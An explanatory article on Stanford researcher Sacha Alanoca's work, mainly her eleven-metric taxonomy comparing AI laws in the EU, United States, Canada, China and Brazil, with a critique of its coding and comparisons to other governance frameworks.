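# Sacha Alanoca on comparing AI regulation across jurisdictions

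## Who is Sacha Alanoca, and what did she do before comparing AI laws?

Sacha Alanoca is a doctoral researcher at Stanford University who studies AI governance, the rules and institutions that societies use to try to steer artificial intelligence. Her main work is a taxonomy of eleven metrics for comparing the AI laws of the European Union, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil, which she published in 2025 with Shira Gur-Arieh, Tom Zick and Kevin Klyman. She has also argued in the Guardian, with Maroussia Lévesque, that the United States regulates AI heavily in areas that get little attention. Most of her earlier work was not about binding law, the subject of both pieces. At the think tank The Future Society, she helped catalogue and score AI projects for an international body that had no power to make binding rules.

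### Career and aims

Alanoca first worked at the OECD Development Centre in Paris and at two think tanks in Brazil and Chile, according to OECD.AI's profile *Sacha Alanoca*. She then joined The Future Society, where she became Senior AI Policy Researcher and Head of Community Development and was managing a project by October 2020. There she coordinated the drafting of Tunisia's national AI strategy with the Tunisian government and GIZ, the German development agency. It is hard to trace what happened to that draft. *Tunisia Announces New Digital Transformation and AI Strategy* (Njoya, 2024) reports that in November 2024 the country's communications technology minister was still describing an AI strategy as something Tunisia planned to carry out.

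She went from The Future Society to the Harvard Kennedy School for a master's in public administration, and was still a student there in June 2023. She co-chaired the school's AI and emerging technology caucus and held a fellowship with the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet. S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, also lists her as a former summer researcher in its profile of her. Before Stanford she worked on the EU's AI Act at the European Commission, according to a profile of her published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. IAPP also calls her an expert for the OECD's AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) and for the Global Partnership on AI, but the Partnership's 2020 reports list her among the contractor's staff, not among the experts appointed by governments.

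Alanoca's doctorate is in communication, not law, and Stanford University's *Doctoral Students* lists her in the journalism, media and culture group. In her Stanford profile, *Sacha Alanoca*, she writes that she has worked since 2018 on governing AI in ways that are "safe, fair, and globally cooperative". She wants ordinary people, not only technology executives, to have a voice in AI rules. She also wants to reduce AI's environmental impact and keep national laws from becoming a patchwork that makes cooperation difficult. The comparison of laws is meant to serve these goals by identifying overlaps and gaps in a form that legislators and civil society can use.

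These aims are political as well as scholarly. She writes openly that AI development should put public accountability ahead of corporate power. Her views don't discredit her comparisons, but they are a reason to look closely at any metric that leaves room for judgement.

### Soft law and hard law

In AI governance, soft law means guidance, principles and voluntary commitments that companies and governments can ignore without punishment. Hard law means binding government rules, backed by penalties or orders to stop. The taxonomy paper, *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), contrasts the British government's 2023 "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which contains no binding requirements, with the EU's AI Act, which carries financial penalties. Because both are called regulation, Alanoca and her co-authors worry that citizens will assume they are protected and trust AI products more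 than they should.

The line between hard and soft law is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* lists international agreements under soft law, whereas *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) puts treaty obligations in its top tier of hard law. The newer scheme seems right about treaties, since they bind the states that ratify them, although most international texts on AI so far have been declarations. The newer scheme also sorts documents by formal legal status, regardless of their practical effect. A regulator's statement of what it expects from firms therefore usually counts as soft law, even if every firm obeys it. The scheme includes a voluntary code only if signing it gives a firm a formal presumption of compliance with a binding duty already in force.

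The OECD AI Principles are the standard example of soft law in this field. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted them in 2019 as a recommendation to governments. The five principles are that AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being; respect human rights, fairness and privacy; be transparent; be robust, secure and safe; and have somebody accountable for it. The OECD updated the text in 2024, and Fritz and Giardini (2024) revised their classification of AI rules to match in *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules*. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, found that governments draw mainly on the principles of accountability and fairness, and that two governments acting on the same principle often require different things of companies.

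The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) grew out of the same approach. Canada and France launched it in June 2020 with thirteen other founding members, including the United States, India, Japan and the European Union. It is voluntary and works through expert reports and pilot projects. *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on responsible AI* lists "fully" realising the OECD's recommendation among GPAI's ambitions. Its experts worked in four groups, covering data governance, responsible AI, the future of work, and commercialisation.

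Governments kept to soft law of this kind for years, partly because they saw little to regulate. According to *The European Union's AI Act*, most policymakers thought AI was beneficial or at worst harmless, and they relied on industry to regulate itself through codes of ethics. Public anxiety grew from 2015, and allegations that Cambridge Analytica had manipulated voters through targeted political messages did much to increase it. Soft law is also practical, because governments can agree on a principle even when they would never agree on a statute, and nobody has to write a definition of AI that will hold up in court.

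*Comparing Apples to Oranges* dates the turn towards hard law to the end of 2022, when generative AI came into wide use, and New America's *Power and Governance in the Age of AI* likewise attributes a flurry of activity to ChatGPT's release that November. This seems correct for the volume of new rules. But generative AI sped up a change that had already begun in Brussels, where the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release.

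### A catalogue of good intentions

In the autumn of 2020, The Future Society carried out two studies for GPAI at the same time. The broader one, *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* (2020), was written for a working group led by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila. Niki Iliadis managed the project and Nicolas Miailhe directed the research. Alanoca was one of three analysts, with Nicolas Moës and Delfina Belli, so the findings are the team's joint work.

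The team listed 214 initiatives from 38 countries and regions. Ethical principles were the subject of 120, governance (ways of putting principles into practice) of 117, and projects for social good of 52, with many initiatives counted in more than one group. The average start date was April 2018 for the ethics group, November 2018 for the governance group and February 2019 for the social good projects. The team interpreted this as a shift from principles to practice. Europe and North America accounted for over 58% of the initiatives and Africa for 1.4%. Of the 179 initiatives on ethics or governance, five came from emerging and developing economies outside China.

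Two rounds of scoring and a check for near-duplicates cut the 214 initiatives to 64, then 35, then 30. The team reported a correlation of 0.36 between first-round and second-round scores and took it as a sign that the first round was sound. That interpretation is generous, because a correlation of 0.36 means that one score accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. The correlation would probably have been higher if the second round had included the weak candidates, but some of the 150 initiatives rejected in the first round might well have passed the second.

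An "initiative" was defined as any deliberate attempt to influence behaviour, through formal or informal means, such as a task force, a set of guidelines, a conference or a piece of legislation. An ethics charter and a statute could therefore count as the same kind of entry. Five years later, Alanoca and her co-authors criticised other frameworks for mixing the two in this way, arguing that it makes people look better protected than they are.

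### Responsible AI in Pandemic Response

The second study, GPAI's *Responsible AI in Pandemic Response* (2020), lists Alanoca as project manager, Samuel Curtis as lead analyst and Miailhe as research director, alongside other analysts and advisers. GPAI's pandemic subgroup, then only weeks old, wanted to know which AI tools were helping against COVID-19 and what GPAI could do to support them. According to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), the project drew five bidders, and its timetable ran from a kick-off meeting on October 7 to a final report on November 23, less than seven weeks later.

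The team found 93 initiatives in 20 countries and regions through a survey of subgroup members and its own desk research. Of these, 65 were tools and applications, 19 were platforms for sharing research or data, 8 were ethical or policy frameworks, and one was a governance mechanism, a European Commission recommendation on mobile data and contact-tracing apps. Sixty of the initiatives concerned society at large (forecasting outbreaks, filtering misinformation, allocating resources), 18 concerned clinical work, and 15 concerned biology.

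Only the tools and platforms, 84 in all, were scored. Two pairs of assessors, policy researchers and medical experts, rated each one from 1 to 5 on two criteria. The first was its relevance to this pandemic and later ones, and the second was its availability, adoption and feasibility. The final score was the average across both criteria and both pairs, so a tool rated 5 and 2 would tie with one rated 4 and 3. The thirty with the highest scores made the shortlist.

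The team then sorted the tools by function and added six to fill gaps, bringing the shortlist to 36. It still found no suitable tool for treating patients in the clinic or for public acceptance of vaccines.

In the last round, the analysts assessed the 36 projects qualitatively on six criteria, using interviews, questionnaires and further reading. They reused the two criteria from the scoring round and added four: how well a project served underrepresented groups and countries, whether its team and backers were trustworthy, whether it could work with other systems and in other regions, and how much GPAI's support could help it.

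The interviews are the most useful part of the study. Developers of software for reading lung scans complained that they had to return to the US Food and Drug Administration whenever they retrained a model on new data, and that approval could take up to a month. Others did not know how thoroughly they had to anonymize patient data to satisfy several countries' privacy laws at once. The makers of a Mexican scan-reading tool could not persuade local hospitals that it would save doctors any work. COVI, a Canadian contact-tracing app that used machine learning to estimate each user's risk, collected more sensitive data than simpler apps, and the public trusted it less.

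Alanoca's team made four recommendations to the subgroup. It should work with bodies such as the World Health Organization to help shape a global framework for governing health data. It should support a central portal where scientists could find data, models and funding for pandemic research. It should work on public acceptance, for instance by encouraging tools that track anti-vaccine sentiment and by explaining how contact-tracing apps protect privacy. And it should set up small task forces to carry out this work.

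The subgroup sent these proposals and their 17 sub-recommendations to its 21 members, and 13 replied. It prioritized the health data framework, public education about apps, and direct support for projects that could bring quick relief, but not the portal. All four recommendations were soft law or practical help, as expected for advice to a body that could not make binding rules. The study did touch on hard law in its passage on drug and device regulators, where the team wanted faster approval.

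### How far to trust the shortlist

The authors acknowledged that they had little time and that their sources favoured projects that were already visible, were known to subgroup members, or had published material in languages the team could read. They single out China as a country with a great deal of AI and "very few initiatives in the catalogue", but on the next page they count it among the four largest contributors. New Zealand is also in the top four, presumably partly because the subgroup included two New Zealanders.

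The team did not point out some other problems with the study. They excluded some projects because Monte Carlo simulation, a method of estimating outcomes from repeated random trials, arguably did not count as AI. Yet the shortlist includes a study of mask-wearing that rests on an epidemic model and a Monte Carlo simulation. It also includes CAIAC, a project in which The Future Society was a partner, and a product from BenevolentAI, whose Joanna Shields sat on the subgroup. The study names The Future Society as a partner in CAIAC but lists Shields without an employer; her post at BenevolentAI appears in a separate report published by GPAI's subgroup. Neither connection proves favouritism, and the co-chairs insisted that the catalogue was not a competition.

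The most telling gap is that the team dropped two criteria it had written, compliance with data rules and alignment with the OECD AI Principles, because the tools were too new, or their makers had published too little, for anyone to judge. The study has "Responsible AI" in its title, but it could not establish whether its tools met the best-known international standard for it. Haste explains part of this, but the gap also reflects how soft law works in practice, since developers who don't have to explain how a tool meets a principle often won't have done so.

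A year later, Curtis, Bora and colleagues (2021) wrote a follow-up, with Curtis as project manager and Alanoca in the lighter role of research advisor. The team compiled a new catalogue of 66 systems and used an OECD framework to classify them by method, data and intended users. GPAI's committee then chose 26 for their potential to grow and to help in the COVID-19 pandemic or the next one. The interim report summarises 11 of these, including five from the 2020 shortlist, such as COVI and the mask-wearing study.

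The summaries are more detailed than the 2020 entries and describe the weaknesses of individual systems. The C-19 Index, for example, predicted who was most at risk of severe illness. Its developers tested three versions on 14,000 COVID-19 cases in New York. The simplest scored 0.731 and the other two 0.810, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means the model perfectly separates high-risk from low-risk patients. But Curtis and colleagues point out that the index was not trained on any real COVID-19 cases. The developers had used other respiratory infections as a substitute, and insurance claims instead of clinical records.

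Meanwhile, medical researchers were asking whether the models worked, which neither GPAI study had asked directly. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) found 2,212 papers from 2020 on reading chest scans. Only 62 passed their quality checks, and they concluded that none of the models in those 62 was fit for potential clinical use. Some developers had used COVID-19 scans from adults and comparison scans from children, so a model could score well just by telling adults from children. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues had covered 232 models by early 2021 in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a running review for the BMJ. They found almost all of the models badly reported and at high risk of bias, and identified two as promising.

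Six of the 36 tools on Alanoca's shortlist were for diagnosis from scans, the class that Roberts and colleagues examined. Their findings don't show that those six failed, since they reviewed published papers and several of the six were commercial products. The findings also don't apply to AlphaFold, the protein-structure system on both GPAI lists, which went on to win its field's main competition by a wide margin. But a tool could reach the shortlist without any independent test of its accuracy. The closest indicator in the scoring scheme was whether a project met its own objectives by its own metrics. Alanoca's team did warn early that scan-reading tools trained mostly on American and European patients might misdiagnose people elsewhere. The study holds up reasonably well as a record of who was building what in 2020, but not as a guide to which tools a hospital should have bought.

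### From voluntary projects to binding rules

In June 2023 Alanoca told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, "We know that self-regulation doesn't work," citing tobacco, social media and cryptocurrency. She added that Sam Altman of OpenAI had welcomed regulation before the US Congress and within days threatened to withdraw from Europe over the AI Act. Her examples show companies resisting binding rules, but they do not quite show that voluntary standards never change what companies do. The criteria that her own team had to abandon in 2020 would have supported her claim better.

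She described the soft-law bodies OECD.AI and GPAI as foundations to build on. She thought a global AI agency could be useful in the long run, but that governments would need time to agree on one, and that laws already under way, especially the AI Act, deserved attention first. She also thought existing harms, such as surveillance and data breaches, should take priority over hypothetical ones. She called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. She expected other countries to follow the EU's risk-based approach but adapt it, because societies may differ in what they consider a risk.

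## How does her taxonomy compare AI laws?

In May 2025, Alanoca and three co-authors published *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, with funding from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. Alanoca, Gur-Arieh and Zick presented it to AI governance professionals in Boston that September. According to IAPP's *Beyond Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), Gur-Arieh was then a doctoral candidate in law at Harvard, and Zick was director of responsible AI at the brokerage Charles Schwab.

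### One name for very different rules

Alanoca and her three co-authors start by objecting that the term "AI regulation" covers both Britain's non-binding policy paper and the EU's AI Act, which carries fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. They argue that this can create a false sense of safety and give governments less reason to go beyond voluntary guidance. They also accuse some countries, which they don't name, of using the term as a smokescreen for weak protection. In their view, trade unions and charities that can't tell which texts matter are less likely to take part in drafting them, which leaves more room for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to govern it.

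The argument is plausible, but the authors cite no survey or experiment to show that the label misleads anyone. Someone who learns that Britain has no AI law could also make the opposite mistake and assume that nothing binds firms that use AI. *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy* (2023), by Huw Roberts and his co-authors for CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports GPAI's experts, describes how Britain asked its regulators to apply their existing powers to AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) found that the country still relied on those regulators. The British policy paper created no new duties, but firms that use AI must still obey the laws that the regulators enforce.

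In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) make a similar complaint about the United States, where state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, but theirs is about subject matter. Colorado's AI Act targets bias in automated decisions and California's SB 53 targets catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, yet the media call both landmark AI legislation. A legislator might conclude that one big AI bill would deal with everything. Sorting hard law from soft law does not clear up this confusion, since both laws are statutes.

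### From five texts to eleven metrics

Alanoca and her co-authors chose their texts by three criteria. Each text had to impose enforceable duties that were in force or close to it. The set had to include different styles of regulation, from full statutes to executive orders, and each jurisdiction had to influence AI rules elsewhere. They left out countries with only principles or voluntary guidance. They selected the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, and Brazil's Bill 2338/2023.

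They then interviewed regulators and independent experts, and they thank fifteen people by name. One is Filipe Medon, a Brazilian law professor who also advised on *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy* (Ziosi, Roberts and Guedes, 2024), the second phase of CEIMIA's project. Medon sat on the commission of jurists appointed by the Brazilian Senate to draft its AI bill. People who help write a law know what they meant by it, but they also have a stake in how it looks. Alanoca and her coauthors acknowledge that insiders and outsiders could give conflicting accounts, and they checked several sources against each other.

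To choose its metrics, the team studied technology regulation from 2000 onwards and revised its list of features over several rounds as experts commented. In principle, a feature qualified if it was essential to the laws, appeared in all of them and could be measured "without excessive discretion". The team then coded each text by filling in a table with a quotation or short description for every feature, and met regularly to settle discrepancies. Graphic designers helped turn the tables into an interactive visualisation for people who would never read the laws themselves.

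The finished taxonomy has eleven metrics. Five have sub-items, and two others are each a pair of opposites.

| Metric | What it records | Sub-items |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Whether the law has formal approval yet | None |
| Novelty | Whether lawmakers wrote it for AI or adapted an older framework | None |
| Maturity of the digital legal landscape | How developed the surrounding rules are, such as AI strategies, data protection and content moderation | None |
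| Reach | Whose conduct the law covers | Industry; government agencies; individuals |
| Enforcement | How authorities monitor and secure compliance | Continued reporting; third-party audits; existing or new agency; liability; regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of AI systems) |
| Sanctions | What authorities can do to violators | Criminal charges; fines; temporary injunctions (orders to halt a system) |
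| Operationalisation | How general duties become workable in practice | Standard setting; internal or external auditing; technical expertise inside the regulator |
| International cooperation | Alignment with global frameworks such as the OECD AI Principles | None |
| Stakeholder consultation | Who had a say in the law | Civil society; private sector |
| Regulatory approach | When the law intervenes | Ex ante (duties before release); ex post (remedies and penalties after harm) |
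| Regulatory focus | What triggers the rules | Technology-focused (the kind of AI system); application-focused (the use of the system) |

The list doesn't follow the authors' rule that every feature should appear in all five laws. For example, only the EU's act and Brazil's bill provide for sandboxes. The authors were right to break the rule, because a feature that all the laws share doesn't help readers distinguish between them.

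A more serious problem is that *Comparing Apples to Oranges* draws its metrics largely from the same five texts it uses them to describe, so they were bound to fit those texts to some extent. The paper does not test them on a sixth law. CEIMIA's researchers also began with five jurisdictions, but they checked their categories against a random sample of policies from other countries. In the second phase, Ziosi and colleagues applied those categories to Brazil, South Korea, Japan, Israel and Singapore.

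### Canada's bill, row by row

Alanoca and her co-authors apply the taxonomy to Canada's AI and Data Act, among other laws. Under status, they record a bill that the government introduced in June 2022 and that stalled for good before the 2025 federal election. Under novelty, they count it as new law, although it was part of Bill C-27, a larger package that would also have overhauled federal privacy law. Under maturity, they credit Canada with well-developed soft law, including one of the first national AI strategies, but note that the bill left many of its essential parts to future regulations. The bill covered only industry, while federal agencies and individuals had voluntary guidance or nothing.

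The bill would have given most enforcement powers to the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry. It centred on "high-impact" systems, those that significantly affect people's health, safety or rights. Anyone responsible for such a system would have had to notify the minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had broken the rules, the minister could have ordered that person to carry out an audit or hire an independent auditor. An AI and Data Commissioner would have supported the minister. The authors classify this as a new role, not a new agency. They find no sandbox and no direct treatment of liability in the bill.

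The sanctions were the harshest part of the bill, which created three criminal offences:

- knowingly possessing or using unlawfully obtained personal information to build or run an AI system, such as training a model on data from a breach;
- making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm or substantial damage to property, or being reckless about this, if it then did so;
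- making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, if it then did so.

The second and third offences required actual harm, so a reckless release that hurt nobody would not have counted. The bill allowed administrative fines for lesser violations, but the government would first have had to consult and write further regulations. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the system posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The taxonomy records this power under injunctions.

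The remaining rows contain more intentions than rules. The government planned to consult on technical standards, and the commissioner "could" build a centre of expertise. For international cooperation, the authors quote the bill's companion document, an explanatory guide in which the government promised to align Canada's approach with those of the EU, Britain and the United States. One consultation row covers the drafting of the bill, and the other covers its later enforcement. On regulatory approach, the authors rate the ex ante requirements "high" and the ex post remedies "medium". On regulatory focus, they describe a bill that covers high-impact uses and does not directly target any type of technology.

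### Where the coding is loose

Many of these entries are easy to check because they quote or closely follow an official text. The ratings are harder to check. The EU's AI Act and Brazil's bill get the same "high" and "medium" as Canada's, but the authors publish no scale for these grades. That leaves much to discretion, although they promised metrics that would leave little. It seems odd that a bill with so many parts still to be written should match the AI Act, which sets out detailed checks on high-risk products before they reach the market. The American order gets a description but no grade.

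The usual safeguard in this kind of research is to have two people code the same text separately and report how often they agreed. Alanoca and her co-authors write that they aligned their interpretations during the work and that a consistent rating system was hard to develop, but they give no figure for agreement. Prabhakar and colleagues, whose framework is newer, offer a better model. They score each criterion against ordered descriptions, tie the score to the provision that supports it, and record what evidence is missing, so a reader who disagrees with a score can at least see where the disagreement lies.

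A formal check would probably have found problems in some of the taxonomy's entries. The authors define liability as legal responsibility for causing harm or for failing to comply with the rules. For China, they list a clause on penalties for non-compliance under both liability and fines. Canada's bill also had penalties for non-compliance, yet its liability row reads "not directly addressed". The authors were probably thinking of punishment for China and compensation for Canada. Audits are also handled inconsistently, since they appear under both enforcement and operationalisation. For Canada, the enforcement row quotes the minister's power to order an audit, while the operationalisation row says the bill does not directly address auditing.

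*Comparing Apples to Oranges* contradicts itself most clearly on Canada's regulatory focus. In the main text, the authors call Canada's approach a hybrid of application-focused and technology-focused rules, like the EU's, and write that Canada updated its proposal to cover general-purpose AI. In the appendix, they write that the bill does not directly target generative AI, general-purpose AI or powerful dual-use models. Perhaps they coded the bill as first introduced and had a later version in mind when they wrote the main text. They do not say which version they coded, so anyone who uses the taxonomy to count hybrid laws will get a different number depending on which part they read.

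The list of eleven metrics also doesn't fully match the analysis. It omits the distinction between horizontal regulation, which sets one body of rules for all sectors, and vertical regulation, which sets separate rules for each. This is one of the main comparisons in the findings, and the abstract names it among the essential metrics. The coding tables include a row for whether a law applies to generative AI, which isn't on the list either.

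The authors present their restriction to binding law as an advance on earlier frameworks, but they apply it loosely, since two of the five texts were bills that had not passed. Including them is defensible and not unusual. Sloane and Wüllhorst also count unenacted rules among the 129 they analyse in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*. Careful readers can see from the status metric which texts are in force, but others might compare the fines in a bill with those in a statute and come away with the false sense of safety that the authors warn about.

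Executive Order 14110 is a harder case because it consisted mainly of instructions to federal agencies. The authors explain that they included it for its enforceable provisions, above all a requirement that developers of advanced AI systems report how much computing power they used in training. That is a real obligation on private companies, and leaving it out would have hidden an important change in American policy. But the authors describe hard law as rules whose breach may lead to financial penalties or a halt to the activity, and by their own coding the order did not directly provide for either. It left sanctions to the agencies' existing powers. The coding table also lists only one direct requirement on industry, while the main text describes two, the second being a duty to report large computing clusters.

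### Other ways to classify the same rules

Alanoca and her co-authors criticise CEIMIA's framework for treating ethical guidelines alongside enforceable law. The criticism is only partly fair, because CEIMIA defines hard and soft law at the outset and explains that it covers both because many governments prefer light-touch regulation, which a study of hard law alone would miss. It also points out that the distinction isn't always sharp, since a voluntary standard can become compulsory in effect once a statute refers to it or customers insist on it. But the framework's seven categories are the definition of AI, key aims, scope, approach to risk, regulatory requirements, monitoring and enforcement, and flexibility and revisions. Legal force is not one of them, so readers have to find out from the descriptions which rules are binding.

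Some of those categories fill gaps in the taxonomy. It has no row for how a law defines AI, which determines the products the law applies to. It also has no row for how a law can be revised, although Alanoca's team wants the tool to outlast political change. The taxonomy is more detailed on enforcement, with separate rows for criminal charges, fines and injunctions where CEIMIA has one broad category. CEIMIA's researchers had tried to build a finer taxonomy of their own but gave up because the categories did not fit such different national approaches. Alanoca's team had trouble with liability and audits even with a narrower set of texts, which suggests that CEIMIA's caution was justified.

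A finer method is to code individual clauses. The Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, did this for eleven rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, including all five in the taxonomy. The team tagged every provision, paragraph by paragraph, from a list of over 70 regulatory requirements (Fritz and Giardini 2024, *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*). Provisions that do the same job get the same tag, even if legislators gave them different names. A companion article, *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (Fritz and Giardini 2024), reports 74 distinct requirements, which the rulebooks impose a total of 744 times. Only three appear in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation.

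Clause-level coding can show, for instance, that two countries both require watermarks on AI-generated material but for different types of content. Alanoca's taxonomy could not show this, because it records that a law has ex ante requirements without listing them. But clause counts are a poor guide to importance, since a minor filing duty and a major prohibition may each count once. And because clause-level coding works from the text of the rules, it can't capture who had a say in drafting them or how mature the surrounding law is, both of which the taxonomy tries to record.

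Curl and Rozenshtein classify policies by purpose and target. They distinguish six kinds of harm: misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. They also divide the AI industry into seven stages at which a government can step in: chipmakers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, supporting platforms and end users. Alanoca's taxonomy reduces all this to a choice between technology and application. It has no row for the harm that a law addresses, so it would not distinguish Colorado's act from California's by harm. *Mapping AI Policy*, however, is a guide for people designing new rules and has no standard table for recording whether an existing law is in force or what penalties it carries.

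The first of the primer's seven design factors complicates one of the taxonomy's metrics. Alanoca and her co-authors classify lawsuits as ex post, a remedy for people whom AI has harmed. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability also works ex ante, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it.

Prabhakar and colleagues compare countries' whole portfolios of official instruments, including funding programmes and guidance, rather than single laws, reasoning that the best-known law may hide both strengths and gaps elsewhere. This lets them include Britain, Japan and Singapore, and avoids using one executive order to represent all American policy. However, a portfolio is much harder to take in than a single law. Other projects have aimed for breadth. Sarliève, Drummond and colleagues (2025), in *A mapping tool for digital regulatory frameworks*, tried out an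 OECD tool on thirteen government-wide efforts to regulate AI. MIT's *AI Governance Map* used a language model to classify about 1,000 documents by risk, sector, legislative status and other features. Most of those documents are American, and MIT warns that the patterns reflect this.

All these schemes are based mainly on documents, which limits what they can show about enforcement. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which found that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. The taxonomy's sanctions metric covers severity, such as the size of the largest fine. Certainty depends on whether a regulator has the staff and money to catch violators. None of the taxonomy's eleven metrics records enforcement budgets, which Alanoca and her co-authors list among the information that was hard to obtain.

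## What did the five-jurisdiction comparison find, and how much still holds?

Alanoca and her co-authors found that no two of the five laws they compared match on every dimension. The EU's AI Act, Canada's bill and Brazil's bill are similar in scope and focus. The American order and China's measures both concentrate on types of technology, but differ on almost everything else. The table gives the main results of *Comparing Apples to Oranges* as they stood in May 2025.

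| Law | Surrounding digital law | Scope | Timing of duties | Focus | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mature | Mainly horizontal | Ex ante high, ex post medium | Both uses and technology | Largely central |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Least mature | Vertical | No grade; ex ante for the most powerful models | Technology | Dispersed |
| Canada's AI and Data Act (bill) | Middling | Mainly horizontal | Ex ante high, ex post medium | Both, though the appendix lists uses only | Largely central |
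| China's Interim Measures | Mature | In between | Ex ante high, ex post high | Mainly technology | Highly central |
| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Middling | Mainly horizontal | Ex ante high, ex post medium | Both uses and technology | Dispersed |

In December 2026, only the EU's act and China's measures are law.

### How the laws differ

The column on surrounding law measures how much digital law a jurisdiction has, not how well that law protects people. China ranks beside the EU because it has a privacy statute and rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, although those rules also serve to control information online. The United States comes last because it has no comprehensive federal law on technology and relies on lawsuits and older sectoral statutes.

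The laws also moved at very different speeds. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and had a final version by July. The AI Act took more than three years. Alanoca and her co-authors attribute such gaps to the breadth of the law, the type of legal instrument and how far a government centralises power. President Biden's order needed no vote in Congress, which is also why his successor could easily undo it.

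The AI Act covers all sectors and sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. It bans practices such as social scoring, puts strict duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and education, requires that users be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and leaves most other systems alone (Coringrato 2025, *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Brazil's bill has three tiers, and Canada's singled out "high-impact" systems. China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but a single regulator issues them under broad national statutes, so the authors place it between horizontal and vertical.

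For the United States, Alanoca and her co-authors switch from classifying a text to classifying a country. The label "vertical" fits the American habit of applying sectoral laws to AI reasonably well. For example, the Federal Trade Commission has explained how credit-reporting law applies to AI that denies people loans or jobs. But the label fits Executive Order 14110 poorly, because the order gave instructions to agencies across the federal government.

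All five texts combine duties before release (ex ante) with consequences afterwards (ex post). The authors think ex ante duties are becoming more attractive because people harmed by an opaque system will struggle to prove what caused the harm and who was at fault. In China, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. China is also the only jurisdiction rated "high" for ex post measures, partly because of a duty to watch for misuse, though that duty does little to help people a system has already harmed.

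The American order was much lighter. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the calculations a computer performs during training. Developers did not need permission to train or release such a model.

The EU's act sets the largest fines, but its best-known figure, 7% of worldwide turnover, applies only to banned practices. Providers of general-purpose AI models can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Brazil's bill would allow fines of up to 50 million reais (about $8 million) or 2% of turnover.

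The European Commission's draft of April 2021 set out to regulate uses of AI rather than types of technology. After generative AI spread in late 2022, negotiators added duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, who now have to document the models' energy consumption and training data and have a copyright policy. According to the authors, Canada and Brazil then extended their own proposals in the same way.

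The three horizontal laws are also the three that cover both uses and technology. The three laws were not independent decisions, because Brazil took its risk tiers from the AI Act and Canada's government acknowledged drawing on the EU's approach. Five laws are too few to show whether horizontal laws tend to cover both or whether Brazil and Canada simply followed the EU.

The classification of enforcement is the least convincing. The authors call the EU's model largely central, but "mixed" would be a better label, because the EU's AI Office leads only on general-purpose AI and national authorities supervise most other systems. The authors also list uneven national capacity as a weakness of the model, which would hardly matter if Brussels enforced the rules.

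Brazil's label depends on a body that does not yet exist, the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), which would be a network of sectoral regulators coordinated by the data protection authority. The authors analyse it as Brazil's enforcement model in the main text, but in the appendix they call the plans for a new authority "tentative but unclear". They also write that it is unclear whether an enforcement authority could punish violations, although their table lists the fines.

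### Participation and regulatory capture

Alanoca and her co-authors found that business had more say than civil society in most of the laws. Their strongest evidence is a preliminary analysis by Andrew Clement, who found that 216 of the 253 stakeholders consulted on Canada's Bill C-27 (85%) came from business. Only a few of the rest represented people whom AI might harm.

Bill C-27 also dealt with privacy, so it would have affected almost any company with customer records, and many of the 216 may have come to talk about privacy rather than AI. The count also doesn't show whether businesses got what they wanted.

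For the other four jurisdictions, the authors give descriptions but no counts. They found no sign that civil society helped draft China's measures, and they write that neither civil society nor industry had a direct part in drafting the American order. They rate Brazil above the others for including civil society. They also praise the EU for this in their conclusion, but their appendix notes a lack of public data on how far civil society was involved in the AI Act or what its contributions changed, so the paper can't establish whether the EU deserves the praise.

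Their account of regulatory capture begins with cost. Following a complicated bill takes time and expertise, and groups that join consultations usually pay their own way. Companies can afford this and most charities can't, so lawmakers hear mainly from industry. The authors expect the results to show up in three places:

- lists of "high-risk" or "high-impact" systems that leave out certain products;
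- computing thresholds set just above the models already on the market;
- technical standards that interpret a legal duty in the way most convenient for companies.

Technical standards get the least public attention. The AI Act states many duties in general terms, and European standards organisations such as CEN and CENELEC work out what a company must do to meet them. A charity that followed the law through Parliament may have no money left to follow the standards work.

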